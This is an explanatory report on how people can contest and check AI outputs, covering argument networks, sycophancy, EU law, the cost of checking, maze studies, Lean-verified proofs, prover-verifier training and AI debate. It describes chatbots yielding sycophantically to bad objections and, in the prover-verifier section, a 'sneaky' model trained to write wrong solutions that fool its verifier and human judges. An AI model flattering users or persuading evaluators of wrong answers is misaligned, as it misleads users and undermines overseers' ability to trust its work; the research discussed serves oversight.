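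The choice of formula also affects how much a challenge can achieve. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) describes a system for labelling data from heating and cooling equipment. Its formula gives an argument with no supporters or attackers a strength between 0.50 and 0.73, whatever its base score. Cutting such an argument's base score to zero therefore leaves it with a strength of 0.50, so a reviewer has to reject it outright to remove its influence. In the software the paper's example follows, the AI agent that writes an argument also scores it, while any argument a reviewer adds starts at 0.85. Akhtar and Freeman suggest using a written scoring guide and a separate assessor instead.

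Repeating an argument can also distort the result. DF-QuAD combines the strengths of several supporters as 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, where each v is one supporter's strength. Suppose the Kenya claim has fallen to 0.35 and someone adds two more supporting arguments, so that it now has three, each with a strength of 0.3. The combined support is then 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657, and the claim rises to 0.53, so the system accepts it again. If the three arguments make the same point in different words, that point has been counted three times, the same kind of double counting that can distort weights of evidence.

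### Corrections that carry over to other cases

In the Kenya example, the user's correction affects only one claim. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents a system in which a correction also applies to later cases. The system recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model turns clinical guidelines into general arguments for and against each of nine treatments, with conditions for when each argument applies. For each patient, the system keeps only the arguments whose conditions the patient meets.

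Dejl and colleagues tested the system on 360 invented patients, comparing its recommendations with rules that an oncologist had reviewed. They then corrected its advice for one elderly patient, for whom it had ranked surgery and high-dose radiotherapy above a suitable drug. For radiotherapy, they slightly lowered the scores of the arguments for it and raised the scores of those against it. The arguments about surgery were already correct, but the system hadn't detected that the tumour's location ruled surgery out, so they clarified the descriptions it used to extract facts about patients.

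Correcting one case raised the share of recommendations that matched the rules from 80.1% to 87.8% across all the patients. That is a large gain, but the same language model also scored 87.8% when asked directly. Dejl and colleagues knew the right answer and adjusted the scores until the high dose fell just below 0.5. A clinician wouldn't already have the right answer, and a mistaken correction would spread to other patients just as easily.

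A good record makes such mistakes easier to find. Akhtar and Freeman propose storing each argument with its source, the model version, the reviewer's name and every edit. Rejected arguments stay in the record but no longer count towards the result, and an auditor can recalculate the result without running the model again. A decision has to pass a further check before the system can use it as a precedent. If the record held only a one-click approval, an engineer investigating a fault months later would know that someone had approved the label but not what they had checked.

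Very few studies have tested these systems with users. Freedman and colleagues planned evaluations with people, Dejl and colleagues left user studies to future work, and Akhtar and Freeman used invented scores for their main worked example. None of the three papers measures how many errors users would correct with an argument network, how many right answers they would overturn or how long they would take.

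### Systems that give way too easily

Chatbots often apologise and change their answers when users object. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. It can make a chatbot look open to challenge when it in fact gives way to bad objections as readily as to good ones.

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, and a user disputes every answer. If the AI changes its answer 90% of the time regardless of who is right, it keeps 8 of its right answers and corrects 18 of its wrong ones, so it ends with 26 right. If it accepts 90% of valid challenges but only 10% of invalid ones, it keeps 72 right answers and corrects 18 wrong ones, so it ends with 90 right. A test of contestability therefore has to include invalid challenges as well as valid ones. The sensitivity index d′, which measures how well the AI distinguishes the two, is 0 for the first AI and about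 2.6 for the second.

Argument networks don't solve this problem by themselves. The guarantee Freedman and colleagues prove also applies to mistaken changes. A user who wrongly cuts the Tanzanian argument from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the original Kenya claim from 0.60 to 0.85. Yin and colleagues warn that users may add misleading evidence, deliberately or by accident, and suggest restricting who can contribute or giving more weight to trusted contributors. They also favour explanations that show which changes would give an option a desired strength. These could help a careful user find the weak points in an argument, but they would also help someone who had already decided on an answer make the network produce it.

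The network at least leaves a specific change that another person can check. A language model might do some of that checking, but the evidence on how well models judge arguments is discouraging. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) asked models to rank the arguments in natural debates without telling them which arguments supported or attacked others. The models partly matched the rankings from a formal method, but their performance depended heavily on the order of the arguments, the length of the debate and the size of the model. A model sensitive to order might uphold a challenge simply because of where it appears.

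*Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) gave models arguments that earlier research on people had classed as strong or weak. The models' ratings didn't reliably reflect the difference. In another replicated study, the arguments were the same in every condition, but most models still varied in how they rated the two sides. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral 4 Small were the exceptions. Newer models may be better judges, but these results are a reason to test a model on known good and bad challenges before letting it decide whether real challenges succeed.

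Some challenges can be checked without judging how convincing an argument is. The bank can check whether the missed payments belong to the applicant, and a program can check whether a quotation appears in its source. Akhtar and Freeman would also check whether a source applies to the case before scoring any argument based on it. When the dispute is about how much a fact should matter, someone with the authority to change the result has to decide and give reasons.

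### Legal rights to contest and to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

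Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest a decision means more than human intervention or a general objection to the outcome. On this reading, a bank employee who reopens a loan application and confirms the refusal without considering the applicant's argument hasn't satisfied that right. But Article 22 of the GDPR, which grants the right, covers decisions based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer really makes the decision and the AI only advises, the applicant may have no right to contest it under Article 22.

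Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to interpret an output, disregard it or override it. This mainly helps the user before a decision is made. After a decision, Article 86 gives an affected person the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and hiring. It applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 doesn't itself require anyone to reconsider the decision.

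Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. The main obligations for high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). Models lawfully on the market before the relevant date can generally stay on sale without meeting the new obligations unless their design changes significantly.

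Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and Cuatrecasas lists no new date for it, so the original date of 2 August 2026 still appears to apply. But the right to an explanation depends on whether a system counts as high-risk, and the rules for classifying stand-alone systems don't apply until December 2027. It is unclear whether a rejected loan applicant could use Article 86 to get an explanation before then.

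## What does checking cost, and when do people skip it?

A rejected loan applicant may have good reason to spend hours challenging one decision. Someone who uses an AI all day has to decide many times whether an output deserves even a minute. On average, a check pays when

cost of the check < (1 − p) × d × L

Here p is the chance that the output is right, d is the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, and L is the loss from accepting an error. The effort of checking and the loss must be measured in the same unit, such as minutes.

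Suppose an accepted error takes an hour to fix and a check catches 80% of errors. If the AI is right 90% of the time, a check saves an average of 0.1 × 0.8 × 60 = 4.8 minutes. If the AI is right 99% of the time, a check saves only 0.48 minutes, or about 29 seconds. Spending three minutes checking each output is therefore worthwhile at 90% accuracy but not at 99%.

So skipping checks isn't always careless. Out of 1,000 outputs, the first system gets 100 wrong, and a user who checks every output still misses 20 of those errors. The second system gets 10 wrong, so a user who checks nothing accepts 10 errors, half as many. But people may give a better system more important work. If the loss from an accepted error (L) rises tenfold while errors become ten times rarer, a check is worth as much as before.

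The rule leaves out right answers that people reject by mistake. In the wildlife experiment by Irons and colleagues, where 30% of the answers were wrong, people with three passages rejected roughly one right answer for every two errors they caught. If only 1% of answers were wrong and people judged both right and wrong answers as accurately as they did in the experiment, they would reject about 20 right answers for every error caught. If each mistaken rejection wasted three minutes, these rejections would cancel nearly the whole benefit of checking, even if catching an error saved an hour.

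The catch rate may also fall as errors become rarer. Research on vigilance, including studies of luggage screening, suggests that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. A reader who has found nothing wrong in 200 summaries may well skim the next one. If d fell from 0.8 to 0.5 for the more accurate system, a check would be worth only 18 seconds. The size of the drop is uncertain because reading a summary differs from searching an X-ray image.

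Users also have to guess p. Someone who thinks an AI is right 99% of the time, when the true figure is 90%, will skip a two-minute check that is worth 4.8 minutes. This is a good argument for calibrated trust, because even though verification support can make checks quicker, users still need a roughly accurate belief about the system to know when a check is worth the time. People who stop checking also stop finding the errors that would correct their belief, a risk that the psychologist Sophie Nightingale describes in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*.

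### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance is partly a choice, in which people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the ease of accepting the AI's answer. They tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of engaging.

Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot tests. Some participants also saw the AI's path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. The five studies involved 731 people, but the second and third reused data from earlier ones, so the participant counts in the table add up to more than 731.

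| Study | People | What varied | Estimated effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size, and whether people saw a highlighted path | Medium instead of easy maze, no path: +3.97 (2.53 to 5.48). Adding a path: −0.16 (−2.17 to 1.68) in easy mazes, −0.92 (−2.08 to 0.31) in medium, −1.74 (−2.76 to −0.89) in hard |
| 2 | 340 | Highlighted path or written directions | Highlighted instead of written: −1.63 (−2.78 to −0.56) in medium mazes, −1.63 (−2.57 to −0.69) in hard |
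| 3 | 286 | How obvious the AI's mistake was | Path that turns blue after crossing a wall, instead of a plain path: −39.8 (−152.0 to −3.8) |
| 4 | 114 | Bonus of 1 or 50 cents per correct maze | Larger bonus: −0.93 (−1.46 to −0.41). Adding a path: −2.47 (−3.36 to −1.72) |
| 5 | 76 | The value people placed on explanations | 17.0 credits more in medium than easy mazes (5.2 to 28.7), and 18.6 more for highlighted than written paths (9.5 to 27.8) |

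For the first four studies, a negative number means less over-reliance. These estimates are probably differences in log odds, because one interval reaches 152 and two percentages can't differ by more than 100 points. On that reading, the highlighted path in hard mazes cut the odds of accepting a wrong answer by a factor of about 5.7. A person who would otherwise have accepted half of the AI's wrong answers would accept about 15%. With the larger bonus, the same person would accept about 28%.

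The first study fits the idea that an explanation helps only if it saves work. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, and people could solve them quickly without help. Hard mazes were 50 by 50, so searching one took much longer than following the explanation's path to see whether it hit a wall. The path also made people's final answers more accurate in the hard mazes, although Vasconcelos and colleagues hadn't planned that comparison.

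Written directions such as "left, up, right" describe the same path as a highlighted line, but the reader has to trace them step by step. People who saw the written directions relied on wrong answers about as much as people who saw no explanation. This is good evidence for verification support because it separates the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of the work needed to use it.

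In the third study, nobody who saw the path turn blue accepted a wrong answer. But that group had only 15 people, and each saw three wrong answers. That makes 45 chances to accept one, so the true rate of accepting wrong answers could still be several per cent.

The fourth study allows a rough test of the cost rule. The usual pay was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of the mazes in this study, so a perfect check was worth about 12.5 cents, or 37 seconds of a participant's time, with the larger bonus and less than a second with the smaller one. Money clearly wasn't the only reason to check, because people in the first three studies earned no bonus and still caught errors when that was easy. Some participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

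In the fifth study, people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's answer for 100 credits and doing one with the answer and an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower reward after each choice to find how many credits a person would give up for the explanation. People gave up more when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read, as the theory predicts. However, the sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

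### How far do the mazes generalise?

A maze is close to ideal for checking, because a path through a wall is plainly wrong. The persuasive but wrong explanations in the experiment by Si and colleagues had no such visible flaw. The maze participants also practised with immediate feedback, so they had seen the AI make mistakes before the main test, whereas many people who use a chatbot at work rarely learn which of its answers were wrong.

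Vasconcelos and colleagues had first tried to test similar predictions with questions about Wikipedia text, using one paragraph as the easy task and five as the hard one. They stopped those studies early because the effects didn't look large. At least 7 of 17 people in one hard condition, and 17 of 57 in another, said they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text. The researchers concluded that five paragraphs were still too easy to search, and they switched to mazes.

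That account is plausible, but it exposes a weakness in the theory. Whenever an explanation fails to reduce over-reliance, the theory's defenders can say that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard to use. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest both reasons for the null results that Bansal and colleagues reported. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure the effort of checking first and then predict who will skip it. The fifth maze study does part of this, but it measured how much people valued explanations in a different group from the earlier studies, which measured over-reliance.

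The studies also can't show how much the effort of checking matters compared with trust, because the researchers tried to keep trust out of the experiment. They gave the AI no name, called its answers suggestions and didn't reveal its accuracy. In pilot tests, even small changes such as adding a progress bar had affected the results. In a hospital or a law firm, trust, time pressure and responsibility would all vary at once. Easier checks should still reduce over-reliance where a real check is possible, but the maze results are a poor guide to how large the reduction would be elsewhere.

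### People who always check and people who never do

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found surprisingly little variation in whether the same person checked different outputs, though someone who followed the cost rule closely would check some and skip others. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered half of the questions correctly. Participants could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

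Eighty-two people opened at least one page that wasn't an AI tool for every one of the six questions, and 63 never opened one. Checking varied enormously between people but hardly at all between questions. People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open outside pages, which supports the view that trust affects how much people check. Participants opened outside pages about equally often whether the chatbot was right or wrong, though they could hardly have known in advance which answers were wrong. They knew the extension was recording their visits, so they may have checked more than they normally would.

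Opening more ordinary web pages wasn't associated with better answers, probably largely because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which many sources are misleading. The chatbot's wrong answer was also the most common misleading answer in the search results. A quick search could therefore have a d close to zero, or even make a wrong answer look more convincing. Visiting other AI tools was associated with higher accuracy, but the people who did so may have differed in other ways.

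Survey answers about checking are harder to interpret. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees said they relied on AI output without checking its accuracy. In *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025), 84.6% of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria said they cross-checked outputs. Someone who checks only some outputs could truthfully give both answers.

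Even a compulsory checkpoint doesn't guarantee that people will check the output. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, built a tool for literature reviews that stops at several points for the researcher's approval. After using it for about 15 minutes, 22 of 63 participants rated their trust in its unchecked summaries and reports at 4 or 5 out of 5, and 19 rated it at 1 or 2. The ratings measure trust rather than reliance, and nobody completed a full review, so the study doesn't show how many people would have approved a faulty report. Some participants asked for more checkpoints and clearer links to the evidence.

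Watching people work can reveal missed chances to check an answer that a survey would not. Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026), in *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, watched 16 academic researchers use language models for tasks they had already planned, without telling them beforehand that the study was about verification. Only a few participants used Google's Gemini, but none of them tried its double-check function. A checking tool saves no effort if people don't notice it or think to use it.

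### Confidence in one's own checks

People who do check may overestimate how much their checks catch. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times over six months for *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026). Participants solved four maths problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy was 95.2% on a simple percentage problem but 47.8% on the last, which involved finding the best solution under several constraints. On the most complex problems, participants' belief that their solutions were correct exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points.

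The gap is large, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 23 people took part in the final wave, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They asked only participants who had used ChatGPT on a problem whether the solution was correct and whether they could prove it. The accuracy figure seems to cover everyone, so the gap may be between two different groups. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show that AI caused the overconfidence, since people often overestimate their answers to hard problems.

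A larger survey, *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026), had broadly similar results. It analysed 506 accounts from scientists and other researchers, most of them at American universities. In the summer of 2025, each researcher described one time they had used AI for programming and how they had judged the result.

| Check mentioned | Share of accounts |
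|---|---|
| Running the code | 52.8% |
| Inspecting the output | 22.5% |
| Reading the code | 19.4% |
| Inspecting a graph | 16.2% |
| Comparing with a known result | 7.5% |
| Automated tests | 2.8% |
| Review by another person | 2.0% |

Running a program takes little effort and quickly exposes a crash, but it is much worse at exposing a mistake that produces plausible numbers. For example, a program that merges two medical datasets incorrectly might run without an error but drop a tenth of the patients. A check that takes somewhat more effort can catch far more. For instance, one researcher created two small files for which the right answer was easy to work out, then ran the AI's code on them.

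Respondents' confidence in evaluating the AI's output was not reliably related to which checks they reported or how many. It was correlated with their confidence in the AI (0.33) and in their own ability to do the task alone (0.30). People may therefore feel sure of a result because they trust the tool or themselves, not because they have checked it well. But confidence and checking may also appear unrelated because a hard task can call for several checks and still leave a careful person unsure, or because people didn't report everything they did.

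Light checking is also partly an old habit. Only 28.7% of the respondents used unit tests (automatic checks of small parts of a program) in at least about half of their programming work. One researcher admitted that they read the code less as it became longer and more complicated, and relied more on running it. Long code takes more effort to read, but it also has more places where an error can occur.

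### Invented cases, warnings and rewards

Lawyers have unusually strong reasons to check. The Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose filings contained many inaccurate citations, some to cases AI had invented. Scientific American reports that he had promised not to repeat an earlier mistake, then cited nonexistent cases in the next sentence. Researcher Damien Charlotin's database lists more than 1,400 cases in three years in which courts dealt with AI errors, including errors in filings by people who represented themselves. The rate has levelled off at around 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

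These omissions are hard to justify under the cost rule. Suppose a lawyer needs two minutes to look up a citation, the lookup always exposes an invented case, and 99% of the AI's citations are real. The lookup is worthwhile if filing an invented case would be worse for the lawyer than losing 200 minutes, and a court sanction could easily be worse than that. The lawyers may have thought the AI almost never made mistakes, or that nobody would notice, but some probably didn't consider the risk at all. The database can't show how common the behaviour is, because it excludes the lawyers who checked and the invented cases that nobody caught.

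Warnings only sometimes lead users to check AI outputs. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. Students warned about summaries were significantly more likely to verify them, but the maths warning had no significant effect. Some students already trusted the AI's mathematical abilities, and some said the time limit made them check less often. Under the rule, a warning can lower a user's estimate of p, but it doesn't reduce the time or effort that checking takes.

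Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for cases where users leave the thinking to an AI. In one of their experiments, feedback after each item and cash for correct answers both reduced people's deference to a faulty AI without eliminating it. A larger bonus also reduced over-reliance in the maze study. People respond to incentives, but less consistently than a simple calculation would suggest.

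Serious consequences don't guarantee independent judgement either. In a simulation of drone warfare, participants classified images as civilians or enemy combatants and decided whether to fire. A robot then gave feedback that was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants usually changed their minds, although their first judgements had been mostly accurate. Colin Holbrook, one of the researchers, says the participants were trying hard and thought the task mattered. People who care about the result may still defer if they have no good way to settle a disagreement.

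### Who pays for the check?

The person who checks an AI output is often not the person harmed by an error in it. If a lawyer files an invented case, the client may lose an appeal. If a scientist publishes a faulty analysis, other scientists may build on it. Someone who considers only their own losses will then check too little. An employer may also count the minutes that AI saves in drafting but ignore the minutes that employees spend correcting the draft.

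Oyemike and colleagues use "alignment debt" for the extra work that falls on users when an AI doesn't suit their language, culture, internet connection or need for reliable information. Of the 385 people they could classify, 33.8% reported wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources. Of these, 91.5% said they cross-checked outputs, compared with 80.8% of the others. Bad answers may have led people to check more, but people will also notice more errors when they check more often.

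A poor connection may make people check less. About 43% of respondents complained of slow answers or said that the tools needed a stronger signal. They cross-checked slightly less often than the others, at 80.7% against 87.2%. The difference could be due to chance, but a poor connection would make checking harder, since most people who checked used Google and had to load more pages and perhaps pay for more data. If a model also knows less about Kenya than about the United States, a Kenyan user has more errors to find and needs more time or money to find each one.

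The respondents were mostly young, educated and frequent users of AI, so people with less access may need more time or money to check outputs. The survey covered problems and checking habits, and many users said they check outputs, but it didn't measure the time or money they spent checking.

Designers can take over some of the work of checking. In the wildlife experiment, giving people the relevant passages instead of the full article saved about 13 seconds per judgement, with similar overall accuracy. Over a million judgements, that would save roughly 3,600 hours. The company has to build the search and pay to run it, but users no longer have to find the passages themselves.

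### Which outputs should people check?

People who can't check everything need a way to choose what to check. Suppose that an AI produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, that a user has time to check 100, and that every check works perfectly. Each error in the 100 high-stakes outputs loses the user 10 hours, and each error in the rest loses one hour. Errors are equally common in both groups. Suppose also that 60% of the errors are among the 100 outputs the model is least certain about, whatever the stakes. Without any checks, the user can expect to lose 95 hours.

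| How the user picks 100 outputs | Expected errors caught | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | 9.5 hours |
| Highest stakes | 5 | 50 hours |
| Least certain | 30 | 57 hours |

In this invented example, checking by uncertainty does slightly better than checking by stakes. If a high-stakes error lost the user more than 13.5 hours, checking by stakes would do better. The best order combines the two by starting with the outputs that have the highest (1 − p) × L, as long as all checks take about the same time and catch errors equally well.

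Some users naturally check more when the stakes are higher. Of the 187 ChatGPT users whom Ryser and colleagues asked about their experiences, 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One trusted the information completely when a mistake would be acceptable, but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. When more depends on the answer, L rises, so the user has reason to demand more evidence even though the AI is no less accurate. Checking by stakes misses errors in outputs that look unimportant, such as a wrong unit in a table that someone later uses to calculate a dose.

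Checking only the outputs flagged as uncertain misses confident errors. In the example, the 900 outputs that the user never looks at still contain 20 such errors. The method also depends on a good signal of uncertainty, and O'Brien and colleagues cite research showing that language models signal their own uncertainty poorly. Comparing outputs with the source, as Xu and colleagues' writing assistant does, can provide a better signal, but it can also miss errors.

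A random sample misses most errors, but it can reveal problems that the user didn't suspect and the model didn't flag. It also lets the user estimate p. If 5 of 100 randomly chosen outputs are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. Small samples are less informative for very accurate systems, because an AI that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of making no errors in a sample of 100. A user could spend most of their time checking outputs with high stakes or high uncertainty, and check a few others at random.

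Even with a random sample, a user can count only the errors they notice. A user who finds 5 errors but catches only half of those present should expect about 10 in the sample. To estimate the share of errors a checker catches, an organisation can plant known errors among the outputs and count how many the checker finds.

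## What can be done when the user cannot check the answer?

An organisation can plant a known error only if it has someone who can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Many users can't tell the difference for the answers they most depend on, however much time they have. There are four main reasons for this, and the best substitute for checking depends on which one applies.

| Why the user can't check | Example | Possible substitute | What the user still takes on trust |
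|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome isn't settled, or depends on chance | A parole board with a prediction about a prisoner | The system's record in past cases | The record is honest and the new case resembles the old ones |
| The work is too long | A manager with 50,000 lines of code | Splitting the work into parts, or automatic tests | The parts fit together and the tests cover what matters |
| The user lacks the expertise | An engineer with a proof from an unfamiliar field | A proof checker, an AI critic, or a solution written for a weaker checker | The checker works and checks the right claim |
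| The evidence is out of reach | An investor with a summary of confidential contracts | An auditor, or two AI systems that quote the contracts against each other | Whoever has access is competent and shows the relevant parts |

The causes can overlap. A 300-page proof may be both too long and too hard for its reader, and splitting it into pages solves only the problem of length.

### Judging a forecast by its record

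A parole board can at least check how often similar predictions came true. Suppose a system gave each of 250 past prisoners a 20% risk of reoffending. If its forecasts are calibrated, about 50 of them will have reoffended, though the observed rate would usually fall anywhere between 15% and 25% by chance. The board could therefore tell if the true risk was 35%, but probably not if it was 22%.

Calibration alone isn't enough. If a fifth of all prisoners reoffend, a system that gives everyone a 20% risk is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a parole board decide whom to release. The board also needs to know whether prisoners with high scores reoffend more often than prisoners with low ones. That is hard to find out, because the prisoners it doesn't release have no chance to reoffend. A board that follows the system closely will learn little about the prisoners rated dangerous, and may never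 discover that the system was wrong about them.

The board also has to assume that nobody left failures out of the record and that the new case is like the old ones. A new version of the model weakens the second assumption, because most of the record comes from the previous version.

### Splitting long work into parts

When work is hard to check only because it is long, someone can divide it into pieces short enough to check. Wu and colleagues (2021) did this with whole books in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A model summarised short sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary covered the book. A person judging any one step had to read only the text that went into it. The model, which is now very old, matched the quality of human summaries for about 5% of the books.

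Checking each part can still leave errors in the whole. If a report has 20 parts, each 99% likely to be right after checking, and errors in different parts are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Even when every part is right, the combination can be wrong. A summary of a book's second chapter may be accurate but omit a detail that explains the ending, and a reviewer who sees only that chapter cannot know that the detail matters.

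Automatic tests can replace much of the reading of code. A test runs the program on an input whose correct output is known. If a program fails on 1% of the inputs it will meet in use, 300 randomly chosen tests will all pass only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the tests resemble real use and that somebody knows the correct outputs. If one AI writes both the program and the tests, they can share a misunderstanding. For example, both might treat 03/04 as 3 April when the client's files use the American order, and every test would pass.

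### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has the best substitute for expertise. Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, earlier results and a few axioms. The check works the same way whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof.

A recent example is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions and the number of edges on the shortest path between their two furthest corners. On a cube, which has six faces, that number is three. The conjecture was that it never exceeds some polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*). Kalai led a public attempt to settle the conjecture in 2010. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-produced disproof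 that passed Lean's check.

In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts reports believing the result without having looked at the proof, because it has a Lean certificate. Huiberts works on optimisation and could presumably have studied the proof. Someone who could not follow it can also rely on the certificate, provided that the formal statement means what people think it means.

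That condition matters because small changes in wording can turn a hard theorem into a trivial one. To disprove the conjecture, one must show that for every polynomial there is a shape whose distance exceeds it. Someone might instead write that for every shape there is a polynomial that its distance exceeds. This is true of any cube, since its distance is three, which is greater than the constant polynomial zero. Lean would correctly accept a proof of the second statement, but that proof would not disprove the conjecture.

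The manual for Lean accordingly separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. It describes four levels of checking:

1. Two blue check marks in the editor show that the kernel accepted the theorem. They can appear even if an earlier result that the theorem uses has a gap in its proof.
2. A command lists the axioms behind the theorem, which exposes such gaps and any unusual assumptions.
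3. A separate program runs the stored proofs through the kernel again, which catches some bugs and some tricks.
4. The user writes the theorem in a trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it with the kernel and confirms that it proves the theorem in that file.

The manual groups unreviewed AI proofs with deliberately misleading ones and recommends stricter checks for both. Even the fourth level of checking relies on Lean's logic, the kernel, comparator, the isolated environment and the person who wrote the trusted file. But the theorem statement is usually far shorter than the proof, and many more people can check it.

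A reader can also assume that Lean checked more than it did. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by showing that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the formal theorem establishes that at least one such space exists. The accompanying papers claim that there are infinitely many. The lead paper also uses a different argument from the Lean proof, so the check wouldn't reveal an error in the paper's argument. Anyone who wants to rely on the broader claims has to wait for mathematicians to examine the papers.

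A reader also can't use Lean to find out what a theorem implies in practice. The simplex method, a standard way of solving planning problems, moves from corner to corner of shapes like those in the Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts explains that the disproof of the conjecture has limited practical relevance because real software uses tricks that the theory leaves out, but a reader who didn't know this might conclude that planning software is now known to be slow. The smallest shape in the disproof also reportedly has 10^(10^19) dimensions, a figure that Huiberts got from an AI.

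### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

Most answers can't be written as theorems, but a model can learn to explain them in a way that a weaker reader can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this with school maths problems whose answers were known. They repeated a cycle of training:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
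2. A stronger model, the "helpful" prover, learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. A "sneaky" prover learns to write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it.

Rewarding a model only for approval can teach it to persuade its evaluators. Here the helpful prover is rewarded for approval only if its solution is also correct, and the sneaky prover gives the verifier practice at resisting persuasion. During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the verifier, a small model, had checked solutions during training.

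The same people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The training had produced both a model whose work was easier to check and one whose errors were harder to spot. A user can't easily tell from a solution which kind of model wrote it, and has to trust the developer to have released the right one. The method also needs known answers during training, so the result may not carry over to problems nobody can yet solve.

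The helpful prover became more accurate, but not as accurate as a model that Kirchner and colleagues trained only to be correct, whose solutions people found harder to follow. Whether easier checking is worth the lost accuracy depends on what the user does with the solution. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and its user catches 20% of its errors, while a more legible model is right 90% of the time and its user catches 70%. If both users accept every right answer, the first accepts 4 wrong answers in every 100 and the second accepts 3, though the second also has 7 rejected answers to replace instead of 1. In this invented example, the more legible model makes twice as many errors, but fewer go undetected. A user who never checks is better off with the more accurate model.

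### Debate between two systems

An investor who receives an AI's summary of confidential contracts has nothing to check it against. An auditor with access to the contracts could check it, but the investor would then depend on the auditor's competence and independence. Alternatively, two AI systems with access could argue in front of the investor about whether the summary is accurate.

In a typical debate, two AI systems defend different answers and then attack each other's cases, and a judge who knows less than either picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this in *AI safety via debate*. The hope is that the judge won't have to examine a whole argument, because each debater has a reason to point out the weakest step in the other's.

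Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with 1,000 steps. Each states its value after step 500. If the values differ, the first disagreement is in the first half, and if they match, it is in the second. Repeating this about ten times narrows the dispute to a single step, which the judge can work out by hand. In theory, a judge who could otherwise check only answers that come with short proofs (the class NP) could use a debate between perfect players to settle any question in the class PSPACE. PSPACE includes all of NP, as well as questions such as who wins certain long games. But real debaters make mistakes, and few disputes about contracts or medicine come down to a single step.

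In the first experiment, an AI judge saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when two debaters had chosen them. In later experiments, human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine. The debaters were people in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael and colleagues, 2023) and language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024).

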